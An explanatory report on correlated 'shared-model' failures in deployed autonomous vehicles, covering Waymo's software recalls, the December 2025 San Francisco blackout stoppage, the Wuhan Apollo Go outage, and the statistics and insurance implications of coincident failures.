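# Shared-model failures in safety-critical AI: cases from driving and medicine

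## What is a shared-model failure, and why does it matter that failures coincide?

On 11 December 2023, in Phoenix, Arizona, a driverless car belonging to the taxi company Waymo ran into a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. A few minutes later a second Waymo car ran into the same pickup.

The collisions injured nobody and did little damage, but they had the same cause. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that both cars ran the same software, which had wrongly predicted how the towed pickup would move. A shared-model failure is the same kind of failure in several deployed systems, caused at least partly by something they have in common. Reliability engineers have long worried about failures with a common cause in duplicated pumps and valves, and insurers have worried about losses with a common cause, such as a hurricane or a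 cloud outage. Machine-learning researchers took up the problem later, often under the name "algorithmic monoculture", which means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on closely related ones.

The shared component is what the units have in common. It may be a model, a dataset, a sensor, a software module, a support service or a prediction target (the quantity a model learns to predict). In Phoenix it was the software of Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. The trigger is the outside condition that brings out a fault already present in the component. In Phoenix it was a pickup angled across two lanes. The exposed units are the deployed units that encountered the trigger, whether or not they failed.

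The number of exposed units is often the hardest figure to find. Waymo reported the defect to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 driving systems and describes two collisions. The report does not give the number of Waymo cars that passed the tow truck safely, so the failure rate among exposed cars could be two out of two or two out of ten.

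### Four kinds of sharing

The clearest kind of shared-model failure occurs in a fleet whose cars all run the same software release. Two of these cars will probably behave much alike when they meet the same scene. Waymo owned all 444 systems and knew which software each one ran, so it could report that 100 percent of them had the defect.

Products from different makers can also share a part, such as a camera, a perception module or a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to narrower tasks). Each maker adds its own software around the part, which may mask a fault or let it affect the product. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the "component-sharing hypothesis" that systems with shared components will fail the same people more often. Their experiments only partly supported it. Sharing training data reliably made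 failures coincide more, but the effect of sharing a foundation model depended on how developers adapted it. Training a new output layer on top of the unchanged model produced more coincident failures than adjusting the model's own weights.

Systems can also fail together because they depend on the same support service, such as a cloud host, a mobile network or a remote-assistance centre. When the service stops, the models that use it stop too, though they may be quite different from each other and free of error. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Risk Accumulation* (2021) cites an outage at Amazon Web Services in November 2020 that took down a number of websites and online services together.

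Finally, developers may build their models separately but from the same data, or for the same prediction target. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, a paper from the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, imagine several hospitals that each develop a drug-dosage model from similar public datasets and then prescribe wrong doses at the same time. A shared target has a similar effect. If several developers train models to predict what hospitals bill for, because good records of illness are scarce, all the models will misjudge illness where billing doesn't reflect it. This is the loosest kind of sharing. The models have no common code to inspect, so the evidence has to come from comparing their errors.

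### Failing at once and failing again

A failure can be simultaneous, affecting many units within minutes or hours of each other, or repeated, appearing at different times and places whenever the same condition arises. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a repeated failure in which Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus would, in certain circumstances, set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. This fault can appear on any school morning in any city where the cars run.

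The same fault can cause isolated failures or many at once, depending on how far its trigger reaches. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo cars on faster roads might slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane that might be impassable. A burst pipe would expose one or two cars to such flooding, while a citywide storm could expose dozens within an hour. The Phoenix collisions happened close together, but their trigger was a single tow truck, which could affect only the cars on its route.

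How much it matters that failures coincide also depends on who is affected. Ten cars stalling in one evening is a different problem for a fire service than ten stalling over a year, while an insurer that writes annual policies pays for ten in both cases.

### Common causes and correlated errors

Engineers call it a "common-cause failure" when several units fail from one cause, so their failures are not independent. These failures matter most where designers rely on duplicates. If two pumps each fail on one demand in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, the pair fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often, even though each pump's own failure rate is unchanged.

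The first of four criteria in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on classifying such events is broad. Two or more components must fail, be degraded or have deficiencies that would have made them fail if called upon. All 444 Waymo systems would meet that criterion because they all had the deficiency. The criterion makes sense for a nuclear plant, where a backup pump that would not have started is already a safety problem. But it would overstate the harm that has occurred, so it helps to count separately the units that had the fault, those that met the trigger and those that failed.

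Error correlation is the degree to which two systems' predictions are wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. For a classification task, Li and colleagues give each model an error score of 1 when it is wrong about a case and 0 when it is right, then take the correlation between the two models' scores. Accuracy figures do not reveal this correlation. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies and ten excellent job candidates. If all three companies wrongly reject the same two people, those two get no job offers. If each company wrongly rejects a different two, everyone still gets an offer. Each company's error rate is 20 percent in both cases. When every system that could have served a person fails them, the result is called a homogeneous outcome.

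The same paper found this pattern in commercial products. On a test set of about 2,000 spoken-command recordings, speech recognisers from Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 percent (the paper reports accuracy). If their errors were independent, all three would fail together on about 2.7 percent of recordings, the product of the three rates. They failed together on 12.9 percent, nearly five times as many.

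### The arithmetic of coincidence

Suppose that an operator or an insurer is responsible for *n* units, that each fails in a given period with probability *p*, and that the correlation between the failures of any two units is *r*. The expected number of failures is *np*, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

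Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, write the same formula as a sum of two parts. In the first part, each unit contributes *p*(1 − *p*), for a total of *np*(1 − *p*). In the second, each ordered pair of units adds *r* times *p*(1 − *p*), and there are *n*(*n* − 1) such pairs. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of units, so in a large fleet the second part is much larger than the first, even when the correlation is modest.

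If 1,000 units each have a failure probability of *p* = 0.001, the expected number of failures is 1. With *r* = 0, the variance is 0.999 and the standard deviation (the square root of the variance, a typical distance from the average) is about 1. With *r* = 0.1, the variance is about 100.8 and the standard deviation about 10. Hisakado and colleagues' paper also shows that once one unit has failed, the probability that a second given unit fails too is *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. Here that is about 0.101, so a single failure raises the probability for every other unit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10.

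The formula gives the spread of the distribution but not its shape, and many patterns fit the same *p* and *r*. In one that fits these numbers almost exactly, a trigger arrives in about one period in a hundred and each unit then has about a one-in-ten chance of failing; in the other periods nothing fails. The long-run average is still one failure per period, but the failures come in rare batches of about a hundred. Ten or more failures in one period would happen about once in ten million periods if failures were independent, compared with about once in a hundred in this pattern. Periods with no failures also become more common, rising from 37 percent to about 99 percent of the total, so a long clean record is weak evidence that the risk is small. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) describes the same effect among borrowers, where correlation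 makes both unusually high and unusually low numbers of defaults more likely.

Insurers normally cope with uncertainty by covering more units. One car may or may not crash, but the proportion of 10,000 unrelated cars that crash is fairly predictable. Correlation between failures limits this benefit. If each of *n* units fails with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two failures is *r*, the variance of the proportion that fails is *p*(1 − *p*)[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]. As *n* grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero, so the variance approaches *p*(1 − *p*)*r*.

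| Number of units | Standard deviation of the share failing, *r* = 0 | Standard deviation of the share failing, *r* = 0.1 | Independent units with the same spread as the *r* = 0.1 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00% | 1.38% | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.32% | 1.04% | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 1.00% | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.00% | 10.0 |

If the correlation between units' failures, *r*, is 0.1, a fleet of any size is no better diversified than ten independent units, because the limit is 1/*r*. Most of the benefit of a larger fleet has been gained by the hundredth unit. Each unit after that adds as much to expected losses as the earlier ones did, but makes losses hardly any more predictable.

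Aggregation risk, or accumulation risk, is insurers' term for the danger that one cause will produce many losses at once. The American Academy of Actuaries defines it as the likelihood that claim costs will exceed what was anticipated because many exposures depend on the same event or a related one. Munich Re's *Why insurers must own their view of risk*, which is about property insurance, describes how an insurer's diversified set of policies can turn into a concentrated exposure. In the worked example, an insurer of 1,000 independent units would see more than four failures in well under one period in a hundred. With the correlation, it would need enough money to cover a hundred failures.

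The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. The formula also assumes that every unit has the same failure probability and every pair has the same correlation. No real fleet meets these assumptions, because two cars in the same city on the same evening have far more in common than two cars a thousand miles apart. Insurers try to replace the illustrative value with real numbers, which is a harder problem.

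### Which incidents count, and on what evidence

In a shared-model failure, more than one deployed unit fails, the units fail in the same way, they have an identified component in common, and there is some evidence that this component, and not just the trigger, contributed to the failures. Without these four conditions, it would be easy to mistake any group of machines that went wrong on the same day for a shared-model failure.

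The last condition matters most, because units can fail together for reasons unrelated to the component they share. If an earthquake knocks out the scanners in twenty clinics, the make of scanner may have had nothing to do with it. The test is whether units without the component came through the same trigger better. In the flooded-lane filing, the water came from outside, but the defect was in the car's response. The car could detect the flooding and still fail to stop, which points to the software.

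Toups and colleagues compared three deployed speech recognisers and found that they failed on the same recordings far more often than they would if their failures were independent. This would not count as a shared-model failure, because nobody has identified a component that the three products share. Their makers may have trained them on similar data, or some of the recordings may just have been hard. The independence baseline cannot distinguish these explanations. Toups and colleagues chose it partly to avoid defining "hard", since a case that is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another, or for a person.

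Evidence about the cause of a failure comes in three grades. A cause is established if an investigation has found it or a company has admitted it in a formal filing, inferred if only data or tests support it, and suspected if someone has proposed it without any of this evidence. The grade doesn't depend on how much harm followed, so even the trivial Phoenix collisions have an established cause.

Much of the established evidence on driving comes from software recalls. In a software recall, the manufacturer formally reports a safety defect and fixes it by changing the software, often over the air, so the cars need not return to a workshop. The fix may come before the filing. Waymo, for example, had updated its whole fleet by 12 January 2024 and filed in February. The filing still has legal force. Once a manufacturer has notified NHTSA of a safety defect, it may not sell the affected vehicles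 or put them into interstate commerce until it has remedied them, as the agency reminded Waymo in a letter about a later recall.

A recall is good evidence that a defect existed and that many units carried it, but it can be much weaker evidence of why the defect arose. The 2024 filing lists the cause as "NR" (not reported), and the explanation about the towed pickup's odd orientation comes from the description of the defect and from Waymo's blog. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns Waymo cars that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. It attributes this to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. These are different faults, so two cars that entered construction zones at speed may have done so for different reasons.

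## Why did robotaxi fleets stop all at once in San Francisco and Wuhan?

The Phoenix collisions involved two cars and one tow truck. Twice since then, a company's robotaxis (driverless taxis) have stopped in large numbers across a city in one evening. Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Waymo has explained the main cause in a regulatory filing. Baidu has published no explanation, so most of what people say about Wuhan is informed guesswork.

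### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) later told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services in the state, that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 PM.

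A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also asks for confirmation from remote assistance, a team that advises the cars but does not drive them. The car waits in place for an answer, which usually comes quickly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, says the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

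Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon and says its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 PM, confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark intersections. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended the service and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot.

The CPUC counts a "stoppage event" whenever a driverless car stops for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the affected area, almost two for every car that had been there. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to go and move the car. Some cars stopped more than once, so the number of cars that stopped is still unknown.

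Not all of these stops happened at dark signals. Waymo says the total may include cars held up by congestion, erratic drivers or another stationary vehicle. Even if all of them had been at dark signals, fewer than a quarter of the 7,000 crossings would have involved a wait of two minutes or more. The true share is lower, but Waymo has not published the figures needed to calculate it.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the CPUC on behalf of itself and the city's fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Another stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A third blocked a fire unit on its way to a fire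 in Chinatown, and the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about it at 5:46 PM. The city believes its staff were too busy to record every incident. It concedes that it can't easily separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the blackout.

### How a queue can stop a fleet

Waymo has not said how many requests it received or how fast its staff could answer them, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 600 cars are driving around a city and each sends a help request once every 40 minutes, for a total of 15 requests a minute. If the remote staff can answer 20 a minute, cars rarely wait long.

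During a blackout, each car meets more situations it is unsure about and asks for help every 20 minutes instead of every 40. The staff now receive 30 requests a minute but can handle only 20, so the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another five minutes while the staff work through the queue. Doubling the rate of requests has raised the wait from almost nothing to five minutes, and it is still growing.

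The queue grows more slowly as it gets longer, because a waiting car sends no new requests. After ten minutes, about 79 cars are waiting rather than 100. Once 200 cars are waiting, the 400 still moving send 20 requests a minute, which is the most the staff can answer. The queue therefore levels off at about 200 cars, and each new request takes ten minutes to answer. A third of the fleet is then stopped at any moment, though no car has broken down and no member of staff has made a mistake.

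A long queue also outlasts the surge that produced it. If every car in the example went back to sending one request every 40 minutes, the staff would still need almost half an hour to clear the 200 already waiting. This may be one reason the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended the service. Another is that cars still had to finish their trips or return to the depot through dark intersections.

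On real streets, unlike in the example, a waiting car blocks the cars behind it. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from that evening. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that staff may have to free particular cars first to undo such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they could advise a car to proceed when it has nowhere to go.

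It makes sense for a single car at a dark intersection to request confirmation and wait, because the wait is normally short and might prevent a crash. But the disruption to other people depends on how many cars are waiting at once, and a rule written for one car doesn't account for this. Waymo said it had adopted its confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adjusting them to suit the size of its fleet.

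A small remote-assistance team can serve a large fleet if the cars need help at different times, just as an insurer can cover many customers if they don't all make claims at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. This is efficient on an ordinary day, but in a blackout many cars can need help at once. If one pool of agents serves all of Waymo's cities, a surge in San Francisco could also delay answers to cars in Phoenix or Atlanta.

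### How strong is the evidence for the queue?

The backlog counts as an established cause under this report's standard because Waymo admitted it in a formal filing. But the filing is Waymo's account of its own failure, and the admission covers only "a subset of cases", whose size the filing does not give.

The timing supports Waymo's explanation. The same fleet had been dealing with dark signals for about five hours before cars began to get stuck in large numbers at about 5 PM, when the volume of requests and the time it took to answer them rose. But night also falls around then in San Francisco in late December, and traffic had become more disorderly, so the intersections may also have become harder for the cars to judge.

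A failed phone network is another possible explanation. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, and Smith speculated at the time that the cars might have been unable to reach remote assistance. But Waymo reports a surge in requests, and it would have received fewer if most of the cars had lost contact. Some cars may still have lost their connection in places with poor coverage.

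The queue can't explain every blocked street either. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 PM had to move a Waymo car out of the way, more than two and a half hours before requests surged.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. This seems right about the driving model, the software that perceives the road and plans the car's movements, since the cars got through thousands of dark signals. But the cars' stopping rule also contributed, because it made them send the staff all those questions and wait in traffic for answers. San Francisco therefore had two shared components at fault, the stopping rule and the remote-assistance service, and neither would have done much harm without the other.

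Smith also criticizes the stopping rule. The engineering standard SAE J3016 grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. A level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 car can rely on a person to take over when prompted. Robotaxi companies describe their cars as level 4, but Smith says a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane until help comes, in a way that a human driver would not.

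The surge also undermined a safeguard, the Waymo hotline that dispatchers can call to have a driverless car moved when it blocks an emergency vehicle. On the evening of the blackout, dispatchers made 31 calls totaling two hours and 36 minutes, and one caller was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge in remote-assistance requests had slowed its responses to both its cars and the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because the same event stopped the cars and delayed the people who were supposed to clear them.

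The hotline had already failed during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response.

### The fix and the regulators

Waymo has since changed both components. It now receives an internal alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so it can act sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out and tell its cars. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said at the March hearing that cars with this information don't need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

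This should prevent the same queue from forming again, but it removes a safeguard. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks so that a person could catch a car's mistake before it entered the intersection. In a large blackout, the cars will now rely on the driving model without that check, and they will all rely on the same regional notice. If the model misjudges some kind of dark intersection, no person will check its decisions when the cars encounter the most of them.

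Both state regulators, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the CPUC, said they were looking into the stoppage. At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled and called the number a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later it disclosed the 1,593 stops but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future. At the March hearing it apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic. The CPUC had also asked whether other companies' driverless cars had stopped, but Waymo didn't address this in its reply. A comparison with cars that had a different stopping rule would be some of the most useful evidence available.

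The city wants the state to require emergency plans from robotaxi companies, with requirements that grow with fleet size, and to give local agencies data on the number, length and location of stops. In July 2026 the mayor went further and asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events, after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November Waymo paused its San Francisco service again because several cars had got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). A notice about blackouts would not have helped those cars. It is unclear whether remote assistance was overloaded on either occasion.

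Robotaxis had been stalling in San Francisco for years before the blackout. In the months before August 2023, city officials documented dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly and impeding traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors that has since shut down, had groups of cars stall in the city in 2022 and 2023. A shared cause for the Cruise stalls is only suspected, because records of the stops do not identify what caused them.

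### The Wuhan stoppage

Police in Wuhan began receiving calls about stationary Apollo Go cars at about 8:57 PM on 31 March 2026, according to Zhang (2026) in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. The cars had stopped on major roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

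Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, according to Singh in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. The known stops were about a tenth of that fleet. The share of cars on the road that stopped could be much higher, because the officer gave only a minimum count and Baidu has not said how many cars were out that evening.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated section of a ring road when his car stopped abruptly. He told the Chinese outlet Jiemian News that a journey that should have taken 20 minutes took nearly two hours (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). He could have opened the door but stayed inside because of heavy passing traffic. Police reported no injuries, though online videos showed other vehicles hitting stationary robotaxis from behind.

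The only official statement about the cause came from the police, whose preliminary finding in the first hours was a "system failure". The investigation was continuing. The phrase suggests a fault in Apollo Go's technology but could refer to almost any part of it, including the driving model, the cars' computers, the mobile connection and Baidu's servers.

Apollo Go's messages to its passengers were more specific. About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, an automated voice in the car gave a "network issue" as the reason. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article about the later restart, repeats the account of another passenger, whose screen showed a message about a driving system fault, but whose customer-service agent then blamed the network. Neither explanation is good evidence that Apollo Go had diagnosed the problem, since the message may have been a standard one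 and the agent may have known little more than the passenger.

Outside experts have mostly blamed the connection between the cars and Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Jiemian News that so many cars stopping together more likely meant that communication had broken down than that the driving software had failed. His reasoning holds for a flaw in the driving model, which normally appears when a car meets a particular kind of scene, because 100 cars on different roads would be unlikely to meet the same scene at once. But a faulty update or a bad map sent to every car could also stop many of them together without any loss of connection.

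Another theory, from an unnamed industry source, was that some unexpected event had set off a safety self-check in the cars. This is compatible with Zhu's view, because the event could have been a lost connection. By July, a column on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), stated as fact, without giving a source, that the cars had lost contact with the cloud platform and that this had triggered a rule that made them stop where they were.

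No official finding has established the cause of the Wuhan stoppage. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities were investigating and would publish their conclusions. In early September FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed.

Wuhan was clearly a simultaneous failure. It is reasonable to infer that the cars shared a faulty component, because so many stopped in one evening, all from the same operator, and because the preliminary police finding supports this. It is only suspected that the component was the network or the cloud. Whatever the first fault was, the stopping rule probably contributed, because the cars stopped in traffic lanes. Zhu said that they should ideally have pulled over, and Lu's car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded.

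Baidu's logs could narrow the possible causes. If the cars had been waiting for overloaded staff, as in San Francisco, the number of stopped cars would have grown gradually. A lost connection or a bad update would probably have stopped most of them within a few minutes.

### The permit suspension

The stoppage affected Baidu's competitors too. In late April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars (*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, republished by The Star, 2026). Without new permits, companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new trials or expand to new cities. Three government agencies had called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to do their own safety reviews. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

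Apollo Go's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally. But the regulator halted their expansion, whether or not their cars shared any technology with Baidu's. An estimate of the possible losses from a fleet-wide failure would also have to include the harm to competitors from regulatory action.

The suspension appears to be ending. Bloomberg reported on 24 July that some cities were gradually issuing permits again after an industry-wide review finished in late June (republished by The Star as *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*, 2026). The company Momenta received one of the first permits, for trials in Shenzhen. Wuhan residents had been posting videos of Apollo Go cars since early July, some with safety drivers inside. By August, passengers could hail the cars again in some outlying districts, but not in the busy centre.

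China has also drafted a mandatory national standard that addresses the stopping rule. According to 凤凰网科技, the draft, completed in June, requires a self-driving system to choose a reasonable action on its own when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. This covers a car that has lost its connection, which may be what happened in Wuhan, and a car whose request for remote assistance has gone unanswered, which is what happened in San Francisco. The draft is not a finding about the Wuhan stoppage.

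## How does one driving-software error show itself across a fleet?

Waymo's cars stopped in large numbers during the San Francisco blackout because many were waiting for the same remote staff. An error in the driving software usually looks less dramatic, and its first sign may be one empty car hitting a pole in an alley. If several cars later encounter the same trigger, the error can cause a batch of incidents in one night.

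Waymo's recalls are a useful record of how one software error shows itself across a fleet. The company has filed at least eight with NHTSA since February 2024. The first covered 444 cars, and the latest two appear to cover 4,488 each.

### Eight recalls in under three years

Two of the early recalls involved fixed objects. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 cars because of a single collision, in which an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 cars and lists 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers over about two years. None of these collisions injured anyone.

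Waymo filed its latest two recalls on 19 November 2026, one for closed freeway lanes and the other for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Each seems to cover the whole driverless fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The hand-signal recall followed a collision on 8 May. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer. The car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

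| Filed | Trigger | Recorded incidents | Vehicles covered | Remedy | Later recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Pickup towed backwards at an angle | 2 collisions | 444 | New software, December 2023 to January 2024 | None in the later recalls |
| June 2024 | Utility pole within the road's boundaries | 1 collision | 672 | New software and map, May to June 2024 | None in the later recalls |
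| May 2025 | Gates and chains | 16 collisions | 1,212 | New software, November to December 2024 | One collision while the fix was rolling out |
| December 2025 | Stopped school bus | 12 citations | 3,067 | New software, November 2025 | Yes, though not always from the same cause |
| May 2026 | Flooded lane on a faster road | 1 car entered floodwater | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; final fix still in development at filing | Cars entered flooded streets in May and November 2026 |
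| June 2026 | Freeway construction zone | 13 entries | 3,871 | New software and operating changes, June 2026 | 11 closed-lane events in October and November 2026 |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lane | 11 events | 4,488 | No freeway driving; software fix in development | No software fix yet |
| November 2026 | Police directing traffic by hand | 1 collision | 4,488 | New software, September to November 2026 | Too early to tell |

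The incident counts are not comparable across rows, because a traffic offence leads to a citation only if somebody notices it, whereas a collision is usually counted regardless. The last column includes later incidents of the same kind, even those that may have had a different cause.

### Why the second car hit the same pickup

In the towed-pickup case, the tow truck was driving straight in a shared turn lane, where it should not have been. The pickup faced backwards, and the wheels on its rearmost axle were turned to one side. A towed vehicle normally comes back into line behind the one pulling it after a turn, but the pickup stayed at an angle, partly in the travel lane on the right.

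A Waymo car approached from behind in that lane, and its front left hit the pickup. The damage was minor because both vehicles were travelling in the same direction at similar speeds. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA does not describe the software's wrong prediction. One plausible guess is that the software predicted the pickup would straighten out behind the tow truck and clear the lane.

The tow truck carried on with the pickup at the same angle, and the second Waymo car made the same kind of contact.

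The second Waymo car applied the same prediction software as the first to nearly the same scene. A human driver in its place might also have misjudged the pickup, but that would have been a different person's judgement. The first collision had not changed the software, and Waymo began sending out a corrected version only nine days later. Staff could perhaps have warned nearby cars about the tow truck, but it was moving and they had only a few minutes.

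Waymo's analysis found that its cars were exceptionally unlikely to encounter a vehicle towed in this way, which explains why there were so few collisions. That rarity is much less reassuring after a first collision, because the next car with the same software is likely to fail in the same scene.

### What a 100 percent defect estimate means

In each of the six recall reports from February 2024 to June 2026, the estimated share of recalled vehicles with the defect is 100 percent. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* attributed this estimate to regulators and called it a "100% defect rate". Both descriptions are misleading, because Waymo supplied the figure in its own filing, and it is the share of recalled cars that contain the fault, not the rate at which they fail.

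A mechanical defect can affect a much smaller share of recalled cars than a software fault does. If a supplier made some of its brackets from weak steel, a carmaker might recall 10,000 cars and estimate that 5 percent have a bad bracket. Copies of a software release are identical, so if one car has a software fault, all the cars with that release have it.

The utility-pole recall shows how a fault can be in every car and still cause only one recorded collision. Four conditions had to hold at once:

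- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably a measure of how much harm hitting it would do.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have steered around anyway.

All 672 cars had the faulty combination of software and map. A car that never pulled over beside such a pole would have shown no sign of the fault.

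The flood recall is similar. Waymo's report to NHTSA covers 3,791 cars and describes one empty car that detected floodwater on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. Waymo concluded from this one incident that the other cars would respond the same way.

The number of vehicles covered is therefore an upper limit on how many could fail from the fault. For most triggers the real number would be far smaller, since 3,791 cars in different cities cannot all encounter the same flooded road. Waymo also limits each recall by software version and by what the cars can do. The June 2026 recall, for example, covers only cars that can drive on freeways without a person at the wheel.

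When Waymo filed the gates-and-chains recall in May 2025, all 1,212 cars had been running the corrected software for more than four months. A recall figure can include cars that are already fixed because federal law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect even after fixing it, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*.

### Were the cars in the roadwork clusters at one site?

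Freeway roadwork has produced the largest batches of incidents in the series. According to Waymo's June 2026 recall report, amended in July and published by NHTSA, one car drove past a ramp-closure sign into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction and drove between the cones marking the adjacent lane's closure.

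CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports passenger Elliot Slade's account of one of the May incidents. He and his fiancée were travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco when their car sped through a construction zone and police chased it. The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

A fault of this kind could cause a batch of similar errors. A lane closure, unlike the tow truck, stays in one place, often for a whole night, and every car the operator sends along that freeway has to pass it. If one car misjudges the cones, others with the same software may well do the same until someone reroutes them or the road crew reopens the lane.

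But the recall report does not establish that the seven cars passed the same closure. It gives the location only as the San Francisco Bay Area, as does the original June version, also published by NHTSA. All seven cars reportedly made the same kind of manoeuvre, which could have happened at one closure or at several with similar cones. The same uncertainty applies to the five cars in Phoenix, since the report refers to construction zones in the plural.

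The November events are less clear. Rivers, citing the recall documents, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also described a group of three cars that entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. These sound like the three cars from 9 November, but a DMV spokesman dated the Burlingame incident to 5 November, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report in The Straits Times.

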